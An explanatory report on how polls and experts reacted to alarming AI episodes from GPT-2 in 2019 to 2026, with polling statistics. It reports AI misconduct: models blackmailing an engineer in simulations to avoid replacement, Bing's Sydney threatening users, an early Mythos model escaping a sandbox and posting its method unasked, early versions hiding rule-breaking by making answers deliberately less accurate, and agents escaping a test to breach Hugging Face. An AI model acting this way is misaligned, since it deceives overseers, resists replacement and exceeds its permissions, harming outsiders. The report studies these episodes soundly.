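# How Public and Expert Opinion Responded to Alarming AI Episodes, 2019 to 2026

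## What counts as an alarming AI episode, and how can a change of opinion be measured?

An alarming AI episode is a publicised event or disclosure that a reasonable observer could take as evidence that AI is dangerous. Since 2019, companies have held back models they judged too dangerous to release, a chatbot has threatened its users, and in July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step) escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. People who hear of such episodes might come to think AI is more dangerous, decide that the companies are exaggerating for publicity, or lose interest after repeated scares, while others might never hear of them.

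An episode can count as alarming even if it harms nobody. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes an "AI incident", which involves actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which is a potential danger. Yet the OECD's public monitor of incidents and hazards includes an entry based on a warning alone, titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The number of entries in such a monitor can therefore grow because more things go wrong or because more people talk about things going wrong.

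A warning shot is narrower: an alarming episode that people read as a sign of worse to come and that leads them to act. Usage varies a good deal. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list compiled by a research group, quotes one definition on which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe, and another on which any event that raises concern will do. The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened that time, so what one person calls a warning shot another calls a minor bug, since patched. He is right about the word, and that is a good reason to keep two terms. Anyone can judge whether an episode was alarming by looking at the event. Whether it was a warning shot depends on what people thought and did afterwards, and a researcher who picked episodes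 by the reaction would be certain to find a reaction. (Writers also dispute whether clear warning shots will come before a catastrophe at all: the If Anyone Builds It site's *Will there be warning shots?* is doubtful, while *Preparing for a warning shot* treats ambiguous ones as worth planning for.)

The size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the reaction. AI Impacts rates the harm from the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident as too small to measure, but no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. COVID-19 killed millions, and the suspicion that it came from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research, but no significant change of policy. A 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, lists what an event needs besides a strong impression. It should be sudden and unexpected, people should blame AI for it,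 and they should respond with hostility to AI development rather than calls for more AI as a defence. The essay applies this list mostly to imagined disasters, so the criteria are guesses, though sensible ones.

### The episodes in order

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI, an AI developer, announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and released only a much smaller version for fear of malicious use, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).
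- February 2023: The chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which went by the name "Sydney", threatened users, and around 17 February Microsoft cut conversations to five messages, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.
- May and June 2025: Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 would often blackmail an engineer in a simulated office to avoid replacement, and then found rates of up to 96% among leading models, according to Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.
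- 7 April 2026: In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available.
- 16 to 21 July 2026: Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruders were its own models, escaped from a test.
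- 8 September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and two senior colleagues backed him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

These episodes differ a great deal as evidence of danger. The Hugging Face breach was a real intrusion into an outside company's systems. The blackmail took place in a scenario the testers had written. Coxon offered testimony, and Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" in the same article that urged members of Congress to take note of them. Even the breach was open to interpretation. Headlines called the agent "rogue", but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quoted Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who thought it had simply done what it was asked and cheated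 along the way. A person could therefore follow the story and become no more worried without ignoring the facts.

### What each expectation predicts

The four competing expectations for how people respond to an alarming AI episode are updating, cynicism, habituation and no detectable effect. Updating means that people change a belief about AI risk in response to the episode. Cynicism means that they believe the alarm is staged, exaggerated or self-serving, usually as marketing. Habituation means that they react less strongly to each further episode of the same kind.

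Distinguishing the relevant attitudes takes more than one measure, because a person can hold any mixture of them. Belief in the risk is whether people think AI is dangerous. Salience is how high they rank it among the issues they care about, and many people believe in dangers they rarely think about. The other two measures are trust in the companies that build AI and support for regulating them.

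| | Belief in the risk | Salience | Trust in developers | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Rises and stays up | May rise, if the danger seems near | Either way | Rises |
| Cynicism | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Falls | Either way |
| Habituation | Rises at first, then less with each repeat | Shorter peaks each time | Smaller shifts each time | Smaller rises each time |
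| No effect | Stays on its earlier trend | Stays on its earlier trend | Stays on its earlier trend | Stays on its earlier trend |

Two cells are open because the response could go either way. Someone who believes an alarming disclosure may trust the developer less for having built the system, or more for having disclosed the problem. A cynic may support regulation because he thinks the companies are dishonest, or oppose it because he thinks they want it for their own benefit. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and bring in rules that would suit the dominant firms. Coxon evidently anticipated this accusation, since his post included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." A fall in trust is therefore not enough to distinguish cynicism from updating, and belief in the risk must also be measured. If trust falls while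 belief in the risk rises, people have taken the alarm seriously and blamed the company.

A weak reaction to a late episode may be a sign of habituation, but it can have other explanations. In Gwern's account of how habituation might work, Microsoft patches the chatbot, nothing bad follows, people turn Sydney's threats into songs and memes, and the next threatening chatbot no longer seems new. But a weak reaction could also mean that nearly everyone was already worried, so the measure had little room to rise. And if nobody measured the reaction to the early episodes, researchers can't distinguish habituation from no effect.

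The bottom row can mislead in a similar way. If a tenth of the public grows more worried and another tenth grows less worried by the same amount, the average does not change, and a poll that reports only the average will show neither shift.

A poll can also miss a large change of opinion. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which sceptics considered a hypothetical finding that evaluators had identified an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The finding would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The odds would rise tenfold, which means the sceptics would be treating the finding as strong evidence.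 Yet if a survey asked them whether catastrophe was likely, they would answer "no" both before and after the finding.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Tracking questions, which pollsters ask in the same words at several dates, give the best evidence that opinion in a whole population has changed, but such evidence is scarce. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States when they wrote *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Germany had a detailed tracker, with about a thousand respondents a month, from 2020 to 2024. It covered the Sydney episode, but it started after GPT-2 and ended before the blackmail tests. For most episodes, the best available evidence is a question that a pollster happened to repeat. Even when the wording is identical, someone asked about "AI" in 2019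 and again in 2026 may have had quite different machines in mind.

A single poll measures opinion at one time, so it cannot show change. Comparing it with another firm's earlier poll does not help much, because differences in the questions can look like changes in opinion. The choice of which answers to report also matters. In a British government survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two about equal. A headline that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would be accurate but would leave out the largest group. In the surveys of AI opinion covered by the same review, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe, 4% how they feel, and 7% what they do, so belief in the risk is much better covered than any change in behaviour.

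When answers to a tracking question shift sharply after an episode, the cause is still uncertain, because other events in the same weeks may have changed opinion. This confounding is common in AI news. Sydney's threats came less than three months after the launch of ChatGPT, when millions of people were using a capable chatbot for the first time. Coxon's warning came days after OpenAI's leaders had issued their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon drew such a response when more senior people had said much the same since 2023, and pointed to the backlash against data centres, which had become majority opposition in February and March 2026. A respondent angry about her electricity bill might well have told a pollster that September that AI worried her, even if she had never heard of Coxon. Older technologies had the same problem. AI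 Impacts attributes the same rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms, between 1996 and 1999, to both mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and rates both events as having low relevance to the risks of genetic modification.

A partial remedy is for pollsters to also ask about a worry that the episode should not have affected. If worry about losing control of AI rises by five points between two polls, and worry about data centres and electricity prices rises by four, researchers can attribute only about one point of the first rise to the episode. This subtraction is valid only if the two worries would have changed by the same amount without the episode, which nobody can check directly.

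Survey experiments avoid confounding by randomly assigning respondents to read about an episode or to read something else, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from what they read. The setting is less realistic, though, because everyone in the treatment group reads the text, usually carefully and minutes before answering, whereas in life most people see only a headline or miss the story. An experiment can therefore show that information would change minds, but not that it did or that the change lasted a month.

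Surveying the same people before and after an event, with no comparison group, gives weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of this kind from a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Such a survey covers only people who chose to attend a talk on the subject, and they may answer differently afterwards partly because they can tell what the speaker would like to hear.

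In an expert panel, the same specialists answer the same questions repeatedly, so researchers can see who changed their minds and in which direction, even when opposite changes cancel out in the average. Many expert surveys draw a new sample each time and cannot track individual changes. Experts also often expect a result before it makes the news, so if their opinions stay the same afterward, they may have already updated.

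Forum threads are useful for learning what reasons people give, but very poor for estimating how many people hold a view, because the people who post are not a representative sample of readers. Suppose 10,000 people read an announcement and 20% of them think it is marketing. If 3% of those 2,000 cynics leave a comment, but only 0.5% of the other 8,000 readers do, the thread will have 60 cynical comments and 40 others, so a view held by 20% of readers will make up 60% of the comments.

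View counts have a different defect: they don't measure belief. Lichtenberg reports more than 100 million views for Coxon's post, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. He explains why, citing what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it, whatever the evidence. A true warning can spread that way as easily as a false one. Yet elsewhere in the article he treats the views as 100 million accounts signalling that opinion has shifted. The count doesn't show that, because a view is only one appearance on a screen, and some of the people looking were scoffing.

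Press counts measure how many people could have heard about an episode. They are most useful for ruling out an effect on public opinion, since an episode that got almost no coverage can hardly have changed the general public's views. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the blackmail finding drew a lot of media attention, so an effect can't be ruled out on those grounds, but press counts don't measure what readers thought of the stories.

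### How big a change has to be

Two polls of the same unchanged population will give slightly different results, because each reaches different people. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for how large that chance difference can be. If a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ respondents gives some answer in one poll, and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ respondents gives it in a later, independent poll, the margin of error for the change is

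$$\text{MOE}(p_2-p_1)=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The factor 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% standard. If opinion had not changed, 95 out of 100 pairs of polls would differ by less than this margin.

In an invented example, 1,300 people answer a tracking question before an episode and another 1,300 answer it afterward, with about 40% saying each time that they are very worried. Each fraction under the root is 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,300, or about 0.000185. Their sum is 0.00037, its square root is 0.0192, and 1.96 times that is 0.038, which gives a margin of 3.8 points. A rise from 40% to 43% could easily be chance, while a rise to 44% is just outside the margin. The margin printed beside each single poll would be about 2.7 points, and a reader who used it would wrongly conclude that the three-point rise was significant. Franklin works through a real pair of polls from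 early 2007, each of about a thousand American adults, in which approval of President George W. Bush fell from 36% to 32%. The margin for the change was 4.15 points, so the four-point drop was just within it.

Weighting raises the threshold. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits, but this makes the results more variable. The design effect measures that increase. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, divides the sample size by the design effect, so with a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 respondents count as only 667. In the invented case, 1,300 respondents count as 867, the margin grows to 4.6 points, and the rise from 40% to 44% is now smaller than the margin. Many published polls omit the design effect from their stated margin. The calculation also requires a probability sample, in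 which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used one. For the rest, the formula gives at best a rough lower limit on the uncertainty, and it never covers errors from question wording.

A pollster who repeats twenty questions after an episode should expect about one to show a statistically significant change at the 95% confidence level even if nobody has changed their mind. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises waiting to see whether a surprising result appears in other surveys, and trusting a gradual change across a series of polls more than a jump between two.

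Missing a real change is the opposite mistake, and it matters just as much when judging the claim that alarming episodes do nothing. If worry in the invented case really had risen by 3.8 points, about half of all such pairs of polls would fail to detect it, even without weighting. The true rise would have to be around 5.4 points for four in five pairs to detect it. Lowering the threshold to two points would require about 4,600 respondents per poll, or about 6,900 with a design effect of 1.5.

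## What happened when developers withheld GPT-2 and Claude Mythos as too dangerous?

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in February 2019 is the earliest of the episodes, and people who distrust AI companies still cite it as a false alarm. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview seven years later, both critics and defenders compared the two. The decisions were much the same, but Anthropic had far more evidence to support its decision. This time, a pollster also happened to survey largely the same Americans shortly before Anthropic's announcement and again ten weeks after it.

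### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a plausible news story with a named evolutionary biologist. But even on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, OpenAI got reasonable samples only about half the time. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

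OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The company feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. So it published a small version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment, wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the results. OpenAI did not use the word "dangerous" in the announcement or suggest that the model might act on its own.

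Journalists were less restrained. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained of articles with titles like "Brace for the robot apocalypse". By November, The Verge was attributing the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI itself, in an article titled *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still presented "too dangerous to release" as a quotation from OpenAI about GPT-2.

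The best evidence on whether the announcement was marketing comes from Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI labs share or withhold their research. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport, generating fake news about Theresa May and posting it to colleagues, who grew more worried. People had already told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. But he also called the decision to withhold GPT-2 "a symbolic thing", meant to change how labs publish before the change became urgent. In January 2019 he noticed that Google researchers were listing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and he wanted OpenAI to speak first: "We should try and frame this."

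A cynic could take that last remark as evidence of a sales motive, but Cameron was talking about how other labs would behave. By his account, the worry and the wish for attention were both real, though he was looking back from 2020 and had a stake in how the decision looked.

In May OpenAI turned the refusal into a staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while it watched for harm.

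| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Larger versions withheld for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Riskier than the small model, but many others could already build its equal |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Full release likely in a few months, unless partners or misuse gave reason to stop |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

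Between these steps, OpenAI's research partners tested whether the fears were realistic and found that, on the whole, they were. OpenAI reported in August that Cornell University researchers had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda for white supremacy or jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

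When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat. Moving from the half-sized model to the full one also seemed to add little risk, because readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized model's.

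By then, others had already published comparable models. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a full-sized copy, which they had trained on free computing time from Google. In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that such models contributed to the decision to release. Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed malicious users' access to a comparable downloadable model by four to seven months.

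### Who called it hype, and who defended it

The suspicion of marketing arose before anyone could know whether the harms would occur. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to generate hype. A run of failed predictions therefore cannot explain these specialists' cynicism about GPT-2.

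Both sides could cite GPT-2's test results. A researcher joked on Twitter that the model's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record, so now it was dangerous. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next word. A score of 18 means it is about as unsure as if it were choosing at random among 18 words. GPT-2 had lowered the record on that set only slightly, from 18.3 to 17.48. But on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a long passage well enough to guess a word, it lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, compared with 1 or 2 for humans.

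In The Gradient essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman relied on the LAMBADA result. He agreed with the critics that OpenAI had invented little and had mainly used more data and computing power. The critics were right, but the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, and an unoriginal model can still be highly capable.

Shevlane plausibly argues that the warning sounded like a boast because a lab that calls its model newly risky is also calling it newly capable, and researchers get credit for new capabilities. University researchers already resented company labs for being better at marketing their own papers. If this is right, even sincere developers who withhold a model because of what it can do will face the same suspicion.

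Other objections concerned openness. EFF pointed out that journalists had tried the full model before academics could, and that OpenAI had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. No software maker could fix the problem of fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. The staged release and research partnerships later answered part of this complaint, but they did not satisfy Rowan Zellers, who led the University of Washington's Grover project. Grover was a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Zellers told Shevlane that withholding was the biggest danger, because defenders could not study what they would have to defend against.

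Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, even though he expected someone to publish a copy within months. He argued that the field should practise on a low-stakes case before a worse one came along. In a section headed "Legislation Needs Hype", he also conceded that a flat refusal has more emotional force than a delay. He therefore agreed with OpenAI's critics that the decision was partly for show, but he thought that was useful.

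Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, took the threat seriously but would not say whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that copying it would cost around $100,000, so withholding it would give society a couple of months to prepare. But withholding it would not stop a foreign government, which he thought most likely to abuse it, and would leave small groups without a tool to defend themselves.

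### How views had changed by the end of 2019

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion still divided in August, but the argument had shifted to the merits of staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it made little difference for GPT-2, which was easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover and had also staged its release, applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, remained opposed. None of the four was quoted as fearing GPT-2.

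CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described a similar split when it looked back on the year. Machine-learning researchers had criticised the announcement, while people in AI policy had largely welcomed it, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

Some companies held back models without adopting OpenAI's view of the risks, so their actions alone would overstate how far OpenAI had persuaded them. The Israeli firm AI21 Labs delayed its own large model to match OpenAI's schedule, though it said it thought people overemphasised the risk of fake news. Hugging Face also waited, partly because it had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that releasing first seemed unfair. Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and kept it private, according to Cameron, to avoid bad publicity.

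According to Shevlane, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody could talk him out of it. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, phoned him and described how Russia had used disinformation on social media. Leahy came to see the harm as more serious, but he still planned to publish.

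Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, told Leahy that GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. The researcher said it mattered more that labs should be free to hesitate over the far more powerful systems to come. Leahy immediately changed his mind and kept his copy private. It later turned out to be much weaker than the original. GPT-2 was a warning shot for him as this report uses the term, because he took it as a sign of worse to come and acted on it, even though he had by then heard good reasons to think GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless.

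Evidence about the wider public is very limited, since the German tracker had not yet begun. The Cornell researchers surveyed ordinary readers, but asked whether GPT-2's articles were credible, not whether the model was worrying. Howard reported that every layperson he had spoken to reacted with "stunned amazement", but this is anecdotal, and those people may have been delighted rather than worried.

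### Was it a false alarm?

As far as OpenAI could tell, the harms it had listed did not appear in 2019. But until late August, nobody outside a few partner organisations could download anything as good as the full model, so the lack of observed harm is mostly evidence about the smaller versions. It does little to show whether withholding the full model prevented harm or was unnecessary.

How much an observer should conclude from the silence depends on how soon he expected trouble. Suppose that in February 2019 he thought it equally likely that the danger was real or negligible, and that if it was real there was a 30% chance of misuse coming to light by November. After nine quiet months, his probability that the danger was real should be

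$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.41$$

It has fallen from 50% to 41%, which is hardly enough to call the warning a "false alarm". If he had expected misuse to surface with 90% probability, the same absence of visible misuse would have lowered it to 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who took the warning as a forecast of imminent disaster felt more cheated than people who took it as a comment on where the technology was going.

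Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, revisited the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He argued that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Automated junk of roughly the kind OpenAI had feared did appear, in a mild form. Early in 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that he and his colleagues had been receiving "AI slop", machine-written security reports that were plainly wrong or of low quality, which he found "kind of funny".

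Such later harms do not show that withholding GPT-2 was right either, because people produced the junk with stronger models, and delaying a weak one for a few months in 2019 could not have prevented it. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

It is fairer to judge a precaution by what people could have known when they took it: how likely the harm was, how much of it a delay would prevent, and what drawbacks the delay would have. By that standard, OpenAI's decision looks defensible, since the fear was plausible and the delay was short, though the ease of copying limited the benefit and Zellers was right that defenders lost time too. The decision was still poor evidence that AI was dangerous. Clark himself came away chastened and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

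### Claude Mythos: more evidence, the same suspicion

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, and only to find and repair software flaws. The Decoder listed eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributed the decision largely to the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company still judged catastrophic risks to be low.

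The evidence was much more concrete than OpenAI's. In a test using known bugs in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to the machine. In FreeBSD, a related system, it found a 17-year-old bug and built a working exploit without help. In outside testing, it became the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

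Anthropic also reported results that limit the claim. Almost every success in its Firefox test depended on the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. The simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders. Mythos Preview failed against a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer for testing software). These results are evidence of a serious threat to poorly defended systems, but weaker evidence of a threat to well-defended ones. EFF complained in 2019 that OpenAI had offered a list instead of an assessment, and the same complaint would be unfair here. But most outsiders could not run the model, so they had to trust Anthropic's total of "thousands" of flaws.

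The system card also described how early versions of the model had behaved inside the company. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out when an unexpected email arrived while he or she was eating a sandwich in a park. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. It had not reached the files that would let it run independently of Anthropic.

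In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions also broke a rule and then seemed to hide it. One came across the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic saw no clear case of such concealment in the final version. It called this version its best-aligned model so far (the one whose conduct best matched its developers' intentions) but also probably its riskiest. Similarly, an expert mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a novice guide would, because the expert takes them on harder climbs.

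Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast later that month, TechCrunch reported in *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos*. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who says he is about to drop a bomb on you and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few.

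Altman was not neutral, since he ran Anthropic's main rival and his own company had made the same kind of announcement about GPT-2. His joke also had the money going the wrong way, at least at first. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners, who would start paying once that ran out. Even if his charge was true, the bugs existed, and a company can gain customers from an accurate warning.

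Willison took roughly this view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified this time. Better support came from people who were not discussing Mythos. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek had argued in late March that AI agents would transform the search for vulnerabilities, and Kroah-Hartman said that "the world switched" about a month before he spoke, when the reports suddenly changed. Both men had noticed a general change in what AI could do with software, but they could not confirm that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models, the part of Anthropic's claim that looked most like advertising.

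Both camps used GPT-2 as a precedent. The Decoder thought the comparison favoured Anthropic, because GPT-2 had written passable text whereas Mythos Preview was breaking into real software. A commenter in *GPT-2* (2026), a Hacker News thread that AbuAssar started, disagreed, arguing that caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine text would do to society, and calling the warning about Mythos a "marketing gimmick". That argument has some force for text, but Anthropic had based its warning on exploits. Another commenter asked what a company would have to publish for people to accept a warning as genuine, and a third thought it almost impossible to convince them.

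In July 2026, after the dispute over Mythos, Thickstun also cited GPT-2 in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* to cast doubt on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, arguing that investors take a company's warnings about the dangers of AI as a sign of how powerful the technology is.

Anthropic's restriction lasted about nine weeks in its original form, compared with nearly nine months for GPT-2. The company released a successor in two versions on 9 June (the date given by the reference site mythos.one). It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. It lifted some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic thus staged access by type of user, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by model size.

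### Did the Mythos announcement move the public?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that happened to come before and after the announcement. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. It used a probability sample, and 1,241 people answered both surveys, so the evidence is better than for most of the episodes in this report.

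| Share of US adults who | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the country over ten years to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Think government has regulated AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| Think government has regulated AI too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 | −2.8 to +2.9 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

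The surveys found no rise in pessimism about AI. The estimate was a small fall, well within the margin of error, and the interval makes a net rise of more than 2.4 points unlikely. The result was nearly identical among people who answered both surveys, with a fall of 1.4 points (interval −5.1 to +2.3). The surveys could detect a change in opinion, since they recorded a rise of almost twelve points in opposition to local data centres over the same four months.

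Support for regulation may have risen slightly. Among people who answered twice, the share who wanted more regulation rose by 3.4 points, and the interval (−0.3 to +7.1) barely includes zero. Anger over data centres could explain such a rise as easily as Mythos could. If Mythos had changed people's minds, their belief in the danger would normally have risen too.

The surveys could still have missed a real effect. The second began ten weeks after the announcement, long enough for a brief fright to pass, and a week after Anthropic released a safeguarded version of a newer model to the public. Other news in those months may have made people more hopeful and cancelled out an effect of Mythos. Also, the questions asked in both surveys were about AI's overall impact, and someone might well think AI endangers computer networks but still expect it to do more good than harm. Annenberg did not ask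 about hacking, loss of control or trust in Anthropic in either survey.

It is also possible that most respondents never heard of Mythos. Annenberg did not ask about it by name. The share who had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI in general was 45% before the announcement and 43% after it, so the survey shows no sign that the spring's news reached people who had not been following AI.

The flat average might also hide opposite shifts in different groups. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, the share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. Both groups are small, and these changes are within their margins of error of about 12 and 7 points, so they may not reflect real polarisation. The groups' membership also changed, as the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16% to 21%. Extreme views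 barely changed across the whole sample. The share expecting a very negative impact went from 22% to 21%, and the share expecting a very positive one went from 7% to 8%.

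## Did Bing's "Sydney" conversations change opinion in 2023?

Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023. Sydney's threats came during this period, but so did the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and several warnings from famous researchers, and no poll separates their effects. People who followed the Sydney episode closely disagreed about whether it was alarming. Users raised the alarm and Microsoft played it down, whereas OpenAI itself raised the alarm about GPT-2, as Anthropic did about Mythos.

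### What the chatbot did

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced that its search engine, Bing, would include a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and began admitting testers from a waiting list. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got the chatbot to reveal what looked like its secret rules and code name, Sydney. Five days later he asked what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, the chatbot correctly listed his public personal details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted its messages.

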